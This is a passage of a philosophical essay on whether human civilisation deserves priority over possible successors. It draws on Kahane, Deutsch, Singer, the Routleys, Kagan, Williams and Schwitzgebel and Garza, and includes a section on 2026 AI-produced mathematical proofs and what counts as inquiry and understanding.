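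With the same figures, if humanity died out, the total would fall from 100 to 0 in the first universe and from 100,000,000 to 99,999,900 in the second, a loss of 100 units either way. Somebody who simply adds up value, as Sidgwick does with happiness, should apparently regard the two extinctions as equally bad. Yet most people would think the first far worse. One good reason is that nobody would be left in the first universe to settle the empty Earth or begin again. Another is that people care whether the universe contains *any* thought or feeling, as well as how much.

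Kahane also says that rarity can raise a thing's value, not just its significance. A broken antique statue is more precious if it is the only one of its kind, and he thinks the same is true of us. He calls this extrinsic value, meaning value that a thing has through its relation to other things. The 100 units, which stand for what our lives are like in themselves, stay the same, but a solitary civilisation has extra value on top of them.

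It isn't clear that this premium exists. A toothache doesn't get worse when the last other person with toothache recovers, and it would be strange if your friendships became more valuable because a civilisation you had never heard of died out. Rarity seems to matter more for things people collect or study than for lives. But even if Kahane is right, the premium belongs to intelligence on Earth and not specifically to *Homo sapiens*. An equally intelligent successor would share the rarity while both existed and would have all of it once humans were gone.

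Kahane accepts something close to this. He says it is good that beings like us exist, but not especially important that they are human, since others as good or better might have emerged instead. He adds that now we are here, we are not at all easy to replace if life is rare. That was reasonable to say in 2013, but it depends on what replacements are available, and it would stop being true if humans learned to build a civilisation as valuable as their own. Building one would reduce humanity's share of the value just as finding aliens would, from 100 units out of 100 to 100 out of 200, which is hardly a reason not to build it. Kahane's argument therefore gives a powerful reason to keep humanity going while nothing can replace it, but no reason to object to an equal replacement.

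### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch also defends the importance of people, but his argument does not depend on their being alone. He calls people *universal explainers*. Other animals act on knowledge that evolution has mostly built into their genes, whereas people invent explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones. He thinks there is no limit to what people can understand this way.

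Deutsch's reasoning draws on the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He thinks the human mind is universal in a similar sense, and that people can make up for its limited speed and memory with notebooks and machines. If so, humans could in principle understand any explanation that another being could. He also holds that people can bring about anything the laws of nature permit once they know how. Their choices could therefore eventually matter on an astronomical scale.

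This is a high estimate of people, but Deutsch would count anything that creates explanations as a person, including an alien or an artificial mind. His view therefore resembles that of the astronomer in the first section, who ranks humanity first until someone equally thoughtful turns up. It does give humans one kind of protection. If he is right, nothing a successor understood would be forever beyond them, so it could claim their place only by being faster and remembering more. It is unclear how much comfort this offers, since a person could only in principle understand a proof that would take her 10,000 years to read.

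Deutsch's argument also needs a claim about value. The ability to rearrange stars is a form of power, but Kahane distinguishes power from significance and points out that even a supernova has no significance if it makes no difference to value. Deutsch needs to add that what people do with their explanations is good, or that explaining is good in itself. Either way, he has no reason to prefer human explainers to other universal explainers.

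### Whether only humans inquire

Until recently, someone who held the carrier reading could treat all this as hypothetical, because humans were the only carriers. In 2026 it became harder to say that they were the only ones, at least in mathematics.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release on 6 October of results from an unreleased AI model. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on fewer than one in ten.

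Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 problems, or about a third. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or correctable. He was more worried about the majority without a Lean proof.

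Even if many of these results fail, finding proofs that experts have wanted for decades is a large part of what mathematicians do. Someone who denies that the model was inquiring could say that it isn't conscious and so doesn't really seek anything, which is a question for a later section. She could also point out that inquirers usually choose their questions and understand the answers they find.

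Humans chose most of the questions. Mathematicians had posed the famous ones long before, and a company decided which to attempt, not always out of curiosity. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it used its model to attempt the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize, only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. The origin of some other problems is less clear. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, since they were very specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suspected that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI didn't answer a question about this.

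It may not matter much who is right. A doctoral student is still inquiring when she works on a problem her supervisor gave her. But a whole civilisation in which nobody ever chose a question would be strange, because nobody in it would have wanted to know anything. At present, humans are the ones who want to know. The mathematician Terence Tao expects this to continue in some form. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he suggests that mathematicians will still have to decide which results matter and what goals research should pursue. This is a sensible division of labour, but his suggestion isn't evidence that a machine could never choose goals.

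Understanding is more difficult. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations describing three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* recounts that a committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean version, which runs to about a million lines, stated the right problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. So they have good reason to believe the theorem without fully understanding why it is true, much as a driver has good reason to believe that a bridge is safe because an engineer has certified it, without knowing why it stays up.

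A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn from the accompanying paper, either. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. If so, readers of the paper would have been studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

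Still, humans had already accepted proofs that nobody fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, which sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many years and tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had ever understood all of it. The AI company Axiom Math has now translated the whole proof into Lean and found 96 minor errors in the published papers. If inquiry requires a single mind to understand the whole proof, human mathematicians have not always met that condition either. But the mathematicians who wrote the classification presumably understood their own parts and could explain them to a colleague, whereas the Yang–Mills proof may contain long stretches that no person has yet understood.

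Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters, and their disagreement resembles the one between the two readings. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, protested against how AI companies were treating famous problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) quotes their statement that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, says more explicitly in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is *human* understanding. Collas (2026) agrees in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, and calls the theorems a residue of the work.

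Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. In his reply to the medallists, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he says that interpreting what an AI system produces may take a community of mathematicians, as some human proofs already do.

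Scholze's remark need not express the distinct-good reading, though it sounds as if it does. A hospital exists for the health of its patients, which doesn't imply that their health is more valuable than anyone else's. Mathematicians might likewise work for human understanding because they and their students are human, while admitting that an alien's understanding would be just as good. The distinct-good reading requires the further claim that *our* coming to understand a theorem has some value that would be missing if only somebody else understood it. I suspect many mathematicians believe this.

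 It would explain why a proof that nobody can follow disappoints them even when they are sure that it is correct.

The medallists also feared that AI companies would close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques. Some results from late November may count against this. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes many of them as coming from a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors, which would be a new technique. Human mathematicians have not yet documented a full check of the main proofs, so it is too early to say how good the technique is.

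Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for machines. A computer can check a proof without gathering new data, whereas finding out why a fishery collapsed requires going out and counting fish. Success with theorems therefore doesn't show that a machine could do all of science. But it does make the claim that only humans inquire hard to defend without a much narrower definition of inquiry, and someone who narrows the definition each time a machine meets it begins to look like Hayward's human chauvinist.

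She would do better to point out that the second step of her argument refers to human *civilisation* rather than humans. The models learned from human writing and work mostly on human problems for human companies, so they are arguably part of human civilisation. If they are, that civilisation is still the only known bearer of inquiry. But then, as with any definition that counts artificial heirs, putting that civilisation first doesn't protect human beings once the models can inquire without them.

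## The objection that preferring humans is arbitrary

A critic may ask why humans should come first. A defender can point to something humans do, such as inquire, or simply say that they are human. The critic replies that if inquiry is the reason, then nonhumans who inquire as well as we do should count equally, and humans who cannot inquire should count for less. If being human is the reason, the critic says, the defender is treating a biological fact as if it settled a moral question.

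An employer who hires only men to move pianos faces the same difficulty. If he says the job requires strength, he should hire strong women and turn away weak men. If he also turns away strong women, strength is not his reason, and it is fair to ask why being male matters for the job.

### Equal consideration of interests

The best-known version of the objection is Peter Singer's. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he defends the principle of *equal consideration of interests*, under which like interests count equally, whoever has them. Under this principle, if a pig and a child are in equally severe pain for the same length of time, the pig's pain is as strong a reason to act as the child's.

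The principle doesn't require equal treatment or imply that all lives are equally valuable. Hopster notes that Singer thinks it would be absurd to give dogs the vote, because they can't use it. In a later passage that Hopster quotes, Singer says that pain is equally bad in any species, but that how bad death is depends on how far a being was aware of its existence over time and how good its future would have been. A woman with plans for the next thirty years therefore loses more by dying than a mouse does. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan adds that suffering, too, usually does more damage in a human life, because human lives contain more that it can spoil. So a follower of Singer can rescue a farmer from a burning barn before she rescues his horse, but she can't give the farmer's burns extra weight just because he is human.

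Singer supports the principle with an argument from consistency, based on an analogy to racism and sexism. He thinks that the racist's basic moral mistake is to give some people's interests less weight, and that this would be wrong even if races did differ in ability. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, quotes his remark that equality is "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". A neighbour's low score on an intelligence test doesn't affect how much his toothache matters, so it is hard to see why a pig's low intelligence should affect how much its toothache does.

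Carl Cohen, whom Hopster discusses, replied that species, unlike races, differ in morally relevant ways. Steinbock similarly points out that cows cannot benefit from education, whereas women can. Singer can agree with both, since such differences explain why we don't educate cows but don't show that their pain matters less.

Steinbock sees this and makes the stronger claim that certain capacities, such as moral responsibility and the desire to direct one's own life, entitle those who have them to greater consideration. She argues that we value human lives more because of these capacities and that pain stops people from exercising them, so human pain is more deplorable than comparable animal pain. This is plausible for an illness that ends a career, but less so for a cramp that only interrupts sleep. And when pain does wreck a person's plans, a follower of Singer can count those plans as a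 further interest and so reach most of Steinbock's verdicts without giving human pain extra weight.

Steinbock also objects that, on Singer's view, feeding starving children before starving dogs is like a Catholic charity feeding Catholics first. But a starving child usually has far more to lose than a starving dog, so Singer can justify feeding the child first without appealing to species.

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan raises a more serious objection in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016). GREEA's *New paper of F. Jaquet* summarises a paper in which François Jaquet reconstructs this objection as a dilemma. If the principle means that like interests get equal weight without exception, it faces counterexamples, and many people will reject it because they care less about a torturer's comfort than about his victim's. If it means that like interests get equal weight unless there is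 a relevant difference, Singer's argument begs the question, because the speciesist can accept the principle and say that species is a relevant difference. The analogy with racism shows that a biological classification *can* be irrelevant, but the critic still has to argue that species is irrelevant.

Singer's principle also concerns interests, whereas the case for inquiry concerns final value. Someone could accept the principle and still think understanding is the best thing in the universe, but she couldn't use its value as a reason to discount anybody's pain.

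### Looking for a trait that only humans have

Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), made the most thorough attempt to show that no human capacity justifies treating humans as the only beings that matter in themselves. They argue that a trait that could justify this must belong to all properly functioning humans, including infants, and to no nonhuman. It must also explain why humans may use anything that lacks it as a mere instrument. They define *chauvinism* as treating those outside a class as substantially inferior without sufficient justification.

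The Routleys go through more than thirty traits, from using tools to laughing at oneself, and claim that every one fails to justify preferring humans. Many humans lack rationality if it means proving theorems and drawing conclusions from arguments, and many animals have it if it means solving practical problems. The Routleys accept that only humans produce civilisation and culture, but not all humans do, and they see no reason why this ability should decide who matters. They ask why anyone should choose reasoning over the ability to mix concrete, since concrete is far more conspicuous in modern society than reason.

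Aristotle could answer the joke, because he thinks understanding is good in itself and concrete is merely useful. But this answer doesn't meet the third condition, because playing the violin well is also good in itself and doesn't entitle violinists to use other people as they please.

The Routleys' conditions are stricter than some defenders need. Their main target is the view that nonhuman things matter only so far as they serve human purposes. A more moderate defender could hold what they call the Greater Value Thesis, that nonhumans count for something but humans always count for more. She would only have to show that animals count for less, but she would still need a trait that all humans have and no nonhuman has, and the Routleys couldn't find one.

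Some philosophers have tried to avoid searching for a reason to prefer humans by defining "value" as what benefits people. The Routleys compare this to defending a club's exclusions by quoting its rules. A critic who thinks the exclusions are unjust will say the rules are unjust too.

### The last man

Richard Routley had already attacked the idea that all value depends on human interests. In *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, Routley (1973) imagines the last man on Earth, after the collapse of the world system, destroying every animal and plant he can. Routley thinks the man does wrong, even if he kills painlessly, and many readers have agreed.

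People who put human interests first usually have good reasons to protect nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, environmental destruction might harm both present and future people, so some theorists see no need for an ethic that isn't centred on humans. But the last man on Earth has no successors to harm, and he may enjoy destroying nature. If it is still wrong for him to do so, then not all value depends on human interests.

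A defender might say that he wrongs the dead, who wanted the forests to outlive them. That could be true, but his conduct still looks bad if we change the story so that nobody ever cared about the forests. She might say instead that he merely shows a callous character. But smashing the ice on a puddle isn't callous, so his conduct seems callous only because what he destroys matters.

A defender of the human-centred view could argue that nothing will matter once the last man is dead, because nobody will be left to value anything. The Routleys reconstruct an argument of this kind. Values depend on what valuers prefer, valuers prefer what serves their interests, and valuers are human, so values depend on human interests. But people often prefer things that do nothing for them. A woman may leave money in her will to protect an oak that she knows she will never see again. We who judge the last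 man are also alive now, so even if Hayward is right that we can judge only by human benchmarks, we can use them to condemn what happens in a world without humans.

Singer can condemn the last man for killing the animals without attributing value to anything that isn't conscious, because the man deprives them of lives they would have enjoyed. The example requires a value that doesn't depend on feeling only when he cuts down the last tree after every animal is dead, and more people will doubt that he does wrong at that point. The example also doesn't show that nonhumans count as much as humans, since one can condemn the last man and still think it right to sacrifice a forest to save a child.

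A person who values only knowledge has more trouble objecting to the last man. The animals he kills know very little, and his own knowledge would have died with him anyway. Destroying something worth studying, such as a beetle that nobody has described, is a loss of knowledge only if someone would have studied it. Other inquirers might evolve or arrive from space, and that possibility gives a real last man a good reason to stop, since he couldn't be sure that nobody would come. If we stipulate that nobody will, she has to say that killing every animal on Earth is no loss.

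Suppose the last man alive burns the last physics library instead of killing all the animals. Someone who values only knowledge, and thinks it has value even when it is only stored in books, must judge this worse than killing the animals, which is hard to believe. If she thinks knowledge has no value unless somebody reads it, she must conclude that neither act matters. She could agree with Poincaré that nature is worth studying because it is beautiful, and condemn the man for destroying that beauty, but then she would value something besides knowledge.

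### Infants, disabled people and aliens

The defender of inquiry may reply that the dilemma doesn't apply to her, because inquiry gives worth only to civilisations, and people count for their own sake. But she still has to explain why a baby who will live only a week matters, or a man whose disability prevents him from ever asking a question. If they matter because they can suffer and enjoy themselves, so can pigs, and Singer will argue that similar interests deserve equal weight. If they matter because they are human, she is relying on the biological fact of their species. She can put off choosing between these answers while she discusses only civilisations, but she has to choose when she decides whom to experiment on.

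Steinbock tries to avoid this with a threshold. She thinks a being gets its privileged place by having the minimal intelligence that moral capacities require, and that intelligence above that level makes no difference. This explains why a professor counts no more than a bus driver. But some humans fall below the threshold, and Steinbock admits that this is a problem for her view. She doubts that anyone will find a morally relevant difference that justifies experimenting on a chimpanzee rather than on a human with less capacity for reasoning.

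Kevin Donaghy, a philosopher Steinbock discusses, thought it far less serious to kill a person with the intellect of a pig than to kill a normally intelligent one. Steinbock answers that he would also have to think it more serious to kill a cleverer pig than to kill that person, and she doubts that he does. She herself appeals to feeling. She says that severely disabled people depend on us, and that we look at them and think "That could be me." She doesn't know whether her horror at experimenting on them is a moral emotion, but she thinks that giving special care to members of our own species isn't wrong if we meet our obligations to everyone else.

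This seems reasonable, but it is a reason to look after disabled people, not to say that they have greater worth than chimpanzees. Parents can put their daughter first without believing she is the most valuable child in her school.

The infant and the disabled man raise doubts about humans who don't inquire, and aliens who inquire as well as we do raise further doubts about the claim that human civilisation has the highest worth. Suppose a stray star is about to destroy both our civilisation and an equally large and happy alien one, and a third party can save only one. If inquiry is what gives a civilisation its worth, the third party should toss a coin, or save the aliens if they inquire slightly better. A human defender might still beg the third party to save us, as anyone would, but the aliens could make the same plea.

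She could apply a threshold to civilisations as well, so that all civilisations that inquire well enough count equally and better inquirers would not outrank us. But a threshold fits badly with the view that inquiry is the highest final value. If more and deeper inquiry adds nothing to a civilisation's worth once it has passed the threshold, the next thousand years of human science will add nothing to ours. Even if she accepted this, the threshold would only make humanity equal to the aliens.

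### Kagan's reply

Kagan thinks Singer's opponents have a better answer than this. He says he long found the charge of speciesism compelling but now doubts it. He argues that a person can give human interests extra weight without being prejudiced, and that most people who seem to do so are not really speciesists.

On his account, a belief is a prejudice if you hold it on evidence that you wouldn't accept for other beliefs of the same sort. Racists typically defend their views with claims about intelligence or character, on evidence they would reject in any other context. Someone who says that human pain matters more needn't do this. She may find it obvious when she thinks about cases, and if she also trusts her moral intuitions on other subjects, she is applying the same standard throughout.

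In *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, Doran Smolkin objects to this account of prejudice, which does seem too lenient. A racist could drop his bad science and say that he just finds it obvious that his own race matters more. If he also trusted his intuitions about promises and theft, he would pass Kagan's test. Steinbock mentions Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he thinks he is stealing from Jim's owner. His guilt is sincere and needn't rest on any false belief about Jim's intelligence, but most of us would still say that it reflects the prejudice of the society that brought him up.

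*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Kagan's conclusion differently. It treats a belief as a prejudice when the believer is irrational about it, ignores evidence and has bad motives. It lists 25 philosophers who have defended speciesism or views that entail it, including Williams, who thinks it makes perfectly good sense to appeal to species membership in ethics. It would be strange to call all of them less rational, informed or sincere than their opponents. A critic who regards any of them as her equal in these respects can't consistently call that philosopher prejudiced.

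This is a good reason to be polite to people who rank humans first, but it doesn't show that they are right, and the paper doesn't claim that speciesism is true. A careful and well-meaning person can hold an arbitrary view. Even if none of these people are prejudiced, a critic can still ask why species matters, and "it seems so to me" is a weak answer when it doesn't seem so to her.

Kagan's other argument does more to change the dispute. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, recounts his example of Superman, who comes from another planet and belongs to another species. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because of that. Kagan concludes that most of us are *personists*, who attach importance to being a person, roughly a being with self-awareness and at least minimal rationality. He thinks we have mistaken ourselves for speciesists because nearly all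 the persons we know are human.

Some humans are not persons in this sense, and Kagan has to explain why they should count for more than animals with similar minds. He suggests that they do because they *could have been* persons. A man whose brain never developed properly after an illness in infancy would have become a person if he had stayed well, but a pig could never have become one. Kagan calls such people *modal persons*, because philosophers use "modal" to describe what is possible or necessary. On his view, *modal personism*, being a modal person gives someone a higher moral status than an animal with the same capacities. He isn't confident that anyone can defend this view adequately.

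David DeGrazia, a critic of Kagan quoted in BioEdge (2025), accepts that we may regret an accident that prevented someone from becoming a person, but doesn't see why it should raise that individual's moral status. An accident that stops a girl from becoming a surgeon is a misfortune, but it doesn't entitle her to operate. Moral status is different from a right to perform surgery, but Kagan needs to explain why a lost possibility counts towards one and not the other. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* questions whether anyone can explain this without appealing to brute intuition again.

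McMahan's objection in *On 'Modal Personism'* rests on his view that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, not a human organism. An infant born without most of its brain never has the capacity for consciousness, so on this view there was never anyone who could have become a person. He thinks most people with severe cognitive impairments couldn't have been persons either, because they lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious. If he is right, modal personism leaves out most of the humans it was meant to protect. He grants that his view of identity is controversial.

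McMahan also objects to Kagan's definition of modal persons as beings who could have been persons but no longer can. An infant born without most of its brain fits this definition, but a healthy newborn doesn't, because it isn't a person yet but will become one. It would be absurd to give the healthy newborn a lower status for that reason. Kagan could widen the definition to include potential persons, and McMahan thinks he should. But then the interests of a late foetus, which will soon become a person, might count for more than those of a severely disabled adult with similar capacities. And if scientists learned to insert genes that turned a dog into a person over several years, dogs would be potential persons too.

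Replying to Kagan in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer points out that natural law ethicists have long held a similar view, on which a being's interests count for more if typical adults of its species are persons. McMahan had already criticised arguments of this type in *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005). In these arguments, an individual's rank depends on what is normal for its kind, which seems wrong when the individual is unusual. If one crow learned to discuss astronomy, it would be unfair to treat it as an ordinary crow because other crows can't.

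Even if Kagan could answer all of this, his view would not put humans first. Intelligent aliens would be persons, and so would suitable artificial minds. Modal personism can at most raise some humans towards the status of persons, which other species could share. A later version of his view is worse for humans. According to Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, Kagan now holds that moral status rises with the psychological capacities that a being has, will have or could have had. If he is right, a being with much greater capacities than ours would presumably outrank us, as we outrank dogs. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, disputes how much our intuitions support ranking beings by such capacities.

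### Artificial minds that differ in no relevant way

Schwitzgebel and Garza apply the same demand for a relevant difference to artificial minds. They argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between the two must explain why. They also argue that there could be artificial minds that don't differ from us in any such way, and conclude that these would deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans.

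The argument is valid, and its opening premise is hard to deny without making ethics arbitrary. People who reject the conclusion therefore usually claim that every artificial mind would differ from us in some way that matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that only psychological and social properties matter directly. What a being is made of can matter a great deal, but only by affecting its thoughts, feelings and relationships with others.

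They imagine a society in which some members grew from artificial materials without anyone, including themselves, knowing it. Suppose a hospital scan shows that your oldest friend is one of them. She has the same memories and sense of humour that she had yesterday. They think it would be a cruel mistake to care less about her, and most people would surely agree.

They also imagine replacing a small part of somebody's brain with an artificial part that contributes to her psychology exactly as the original did. This wouldn't reduce her rights, and neither would further replacements, so she would still have the same rights once she was wholly artificial. The example assumes that consciousness survives every replacement, which some philosophers deny. The hospital example likewise assumes that the friend is conscious. Both cases are therefore about what is possible, and don't show that any existing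 machine deserves such consideration.

Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that social relationships, such as parenthood, citizenship or membership in a community, may bear directly on moral status. A defender of humans could therefore argue that humans owe more to one another because they belong to one community with a shared history. But such a community doesn't have the same boundary as the species. The artificial friend already belongs to it, while a human tribe that has had no contact with anyone else for thousands of years might not.

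Relationships could even favour machines. People who deliberately create a conscious mind take on responsibility for it, much as parents do for a child, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think they would probably owe it more than they owe human strangers. They don't say that humans should make way for such minds, which requires a further argument. But they do suggest that some possible artificial mind could have more of whatever we value, unless we value natural humanity itself, which they consider a fetish about species membership. Anyone who defends valuing natural humanity itself has to explain why being human is more than a biological fact to humans.

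## Williams's defence of a human point of view

Bernard Williams defends preferring humans in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from late in his life. He argues that "it's a human being" can be a good reason without further justification, and that people who demand some impressive feature to justify the preference are wrong about where reasons come from.

### Important to whom

Williams begins with the Renaissance. Its writers disagreed about whether human beings were splendid or wretched, but nearly all of them assumed that humans had a definite measure of cosmic importance. Few people now think that the measure is high, but Williams finds the same assumption in people who think it is tiny. One of them is Bertrand Russell, who wrote about the smallness of the Earth and the shortness of human life as if they showed how little we matter. Williams calls this a muddle. Russell thought that our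 activities fail a test of cosmic significance, but Williams argues that there is no such test, so it is as much a mistake to say that they fail it as to say that they pass.

For Williams, humans are important to someone, in the way that a town is far from somewhere, and are neither important nor unimportant absolutely. They matter to us, which is unsurprising because we are the humans asking whether they matter.

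Williams thinks our preference for humans need express only that humans matter more to us. This answers the complaint that people who put humans first must secretly believe humans rank high in the universe. A man who spends his savings on his brother's operation may likewise think only that his brother matters more to him, not that his brother is the most important patient in the hospital.

It is less clear that Williams has refuted the idea of impartial value. Kahane thinks that judging cosmic significance requires only comparing the values of different things. Singer doesn't believe that the universe has opinions either. Thomas Nagel, reviewing a book of debates with Singer in The New York Review of Books, explains that Singer takes Sidgwick's "point of view of the Universe" as a metaphor for a standpoint humans can adopt, one of equal concern for every sentient being. To answer Singer,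 Williams has to show that this human standpoint has no special authority over our other ones.

### A reason with nothing behind it

Critics who compare speciesism to racism complain that people who prefer humans give no reason for the preference. Williams answers that hardly any racists have thought that merely mentioning someone's race was a reason to discriminate. They either discriminated without saying anything or, once challenged, made false claims about intelligence or character, which would at least have looked relevant if true. People who favour humans do so openly, as when they speak of human rights, and they don't back up the preference with further claims. For example, someone who hears that people are trapped in a burning building calls for help without asking whether they can reason or make plans.

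The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied in 2010, in an essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", that this difference is accidental. Racists could treat race as a reason in itself, and people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, not how they must, and that Williams admits the difference doesn't prove the human preference innocent. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it means the difference can do little to justify favouring humans. The objection to Kagan's account of prejudice also applies here, since a racist could drop his bad science.

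Williams is more convincing when he asks his critics to justify their own view. A personist would say that killing a woman is more serious than killing a mouse because she is self-aware and has a sense of her own future. Williams asks why those properties are relevant when being human isn't. The personist might answer that we value them, but we also value being human, so this doesn't justify treating the two differently. Or he might answer that the world is better for containing self-aware beings. Williams thinks this amounts to the comforting idea that our own best properties are being "cheered on by the universe". The personist has to stop giving reasons at some point, and Williams sees no objection to other people stopping at the fact that someone is human.

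A racist also reaches a point where he has no further reason to give. To condemn him without condemning himself, Williams argues partly that what racists usually claim is false, and partly that oppressed people can speak for themselves. Animals can't ask for a justification or understand one, so Williams says the only possible question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced.

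Victims of racism can ask for a justification, and animals can't. This is a real difference, but a baby can't ask for one either, and that doesn't make hurting a baby easier to justify. The difference would also disappear if we met creatures who could argue. An alien who asked why her injuries should count for less than a human's would be asking the same question as victims of racism, and "because he's human" would probably sound to her as "because he's white" sounded to them. Williams accepts that such visitors would raise an altogether new sort of question. His answer to the comparison with racism is therefore weakest when the complaint comes from a possible successor.

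Savulescu also objects that species is an arbitrary category, a matter of chromosomes and who can breed with whom. He expects that we wouldn't much mind if we found out that half the human population was made of silicon instead of carbon, and concludes that species was never what mattered to us. Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but he thinks the relevant idea of a human being is the everyday one of a kind we belong to, which people had long before anyone knew about genes. The silicon half would still be human in that sense. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also takes Williams's side against Savulescu, and according to Grau, she too denies that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind.

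The everyday idea is more attractive than the biological one but less definite. If our responses to one another help determine who counts as human, the boundary can move when those responses change. It could expand to include the artificial friend from the hospital scan, and perhaps newcomers who had grown up in human families. It could also shrink, as it did when people refused to see those of other races as fully human. Under a biological definition, at least, whether someone is human doesn't depend on how others see them.

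### What this does to the case for inquiry

Williams defends a human point of view, but his argument undermines the view that human civilisation comes first because of its inquiry. He asks what human culture, intelligence and technology, which are supposed to give us precedence, have to do with, say, eating other animals. The answer would have to be that it is simply better for culture and intelligence to flourish than for other species to flourish, with all the amazing things they do. He thinks the diversity of insects is as spectacular as anything in evolution, and he asks whether we must claim, whenever we use an insecticide, that it is simply better for us to flourish than for them. Even if it were better for one sort of animal to flourish, he adds, it isn't clear why it should be us. His main objection is that "simply better" makes no sense without absolute importance, which he regards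 as the last relic of an enchanted world.

The same objection applies to inquiry. Poincaré calls the search for truth the only end worthy of our activities, and Williams would presumably ask by whose standard it is worthy. If the standard is ours, Poincaré is only saying what he and people like him care about most, and a farmer who cares more about her children has made no mistake. If the standard is supposed to hold whatever anybody cares about, Poincaré is again assuming an examiner. The objection is harder to apply to Monod, but only because his ethic binds only those who have chosen it.

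People can still care about truth as much as before. Williams says that we are right to favour cultural development and to think it very important, as long as we realise that doing so is another expression of the human prejudice and doesn't justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he denied that truth came from anything transcendent, such as Plato's Forms or God, but hoped that truth, as a human institution, would go on sustaining the virtues connected with it. Humans can therefore love inquiry without being able to use it to justify putting humans first.

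If the defender of inquiry accepts this, she can no longer say that inquiry is the highest final value for everyone, or that human civilisation has the highest worth. She can conclude only that humanity's survival comes first *for us*. But she no longer has to worry about a better inquirer. Her old argument gave a more intelligent successor an equal or greater claim, but someone who never valued humans for their intelligence doesn't have to value them less when a more intelligent being appears.

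Williams may dismiss "simply better" too quickly. A doctor who says it is better that a patient lives than that he dies isn't assuming that the universe approves. Savulescu similarly argues that personists can appeal to properties that people value, and to facts such as the badness of suffering, without believing in any cosmic order. Grau grants that someone may value rationality and not humanity, and insists only that her values then have no firmer foundation than Williams's. It is harder to settle whether the badness of suffering gives everyone a reason, regardless of what they value.

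### The observer who feels everything

Suffering is the obvious basis for criticising Williams, since hardly anyone thinks that pain is bad only if it matters from the point of view of the universe. Singer and other utilitarians often explain the moral importance of suffering by appealing to an *ideal observer*, an imaginary figure who knows everything and favours nobody. The observer sympathises equally with everyone, whereas we sympathise more strongly with those who are near us or like us, so utilitarians treat his outlook as a correction of ours.

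Williams suggests taking the observer more seriously than utilitarians do. If, for a few seconds, every pain that any creature is now suffering were as vivid to you as your own, you would feel every burn and every bereavement, and what each animal feels while another eats it. Williams thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that people who grasped it and acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could, along with any others that contained as much suffering.

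The thought experiment is meant to show that the model gets things backwards by treating ordinary sympathy as a poor copy of the observer's. Williams thinks that ordinary sympathy is all we have to start from, and that we can extend it to animals as well as to people because doing so is already part of a humane life. In his view, our inability to care equally about everything is a condition of our sanity, not a prejudice. He points out that animals cause one another a great deal of suffering, so anyone guided by the observer should apparently be policing nature. Williams finds that idea crazy, but McMahan, whom Grau quotes, has written that he is inclined to think we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

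Savulescu and Singer both reply that Williams's observer is a *negative utilitarian*, who wants only to minimise suffering. Singer has never held that view. His own observer would also share in every pleasure, and he says only an extreme pessimist could expect such an observer to want the planet destroyed. Singer can agree with Poincaré that the absence of suffering is only a negative ideal.

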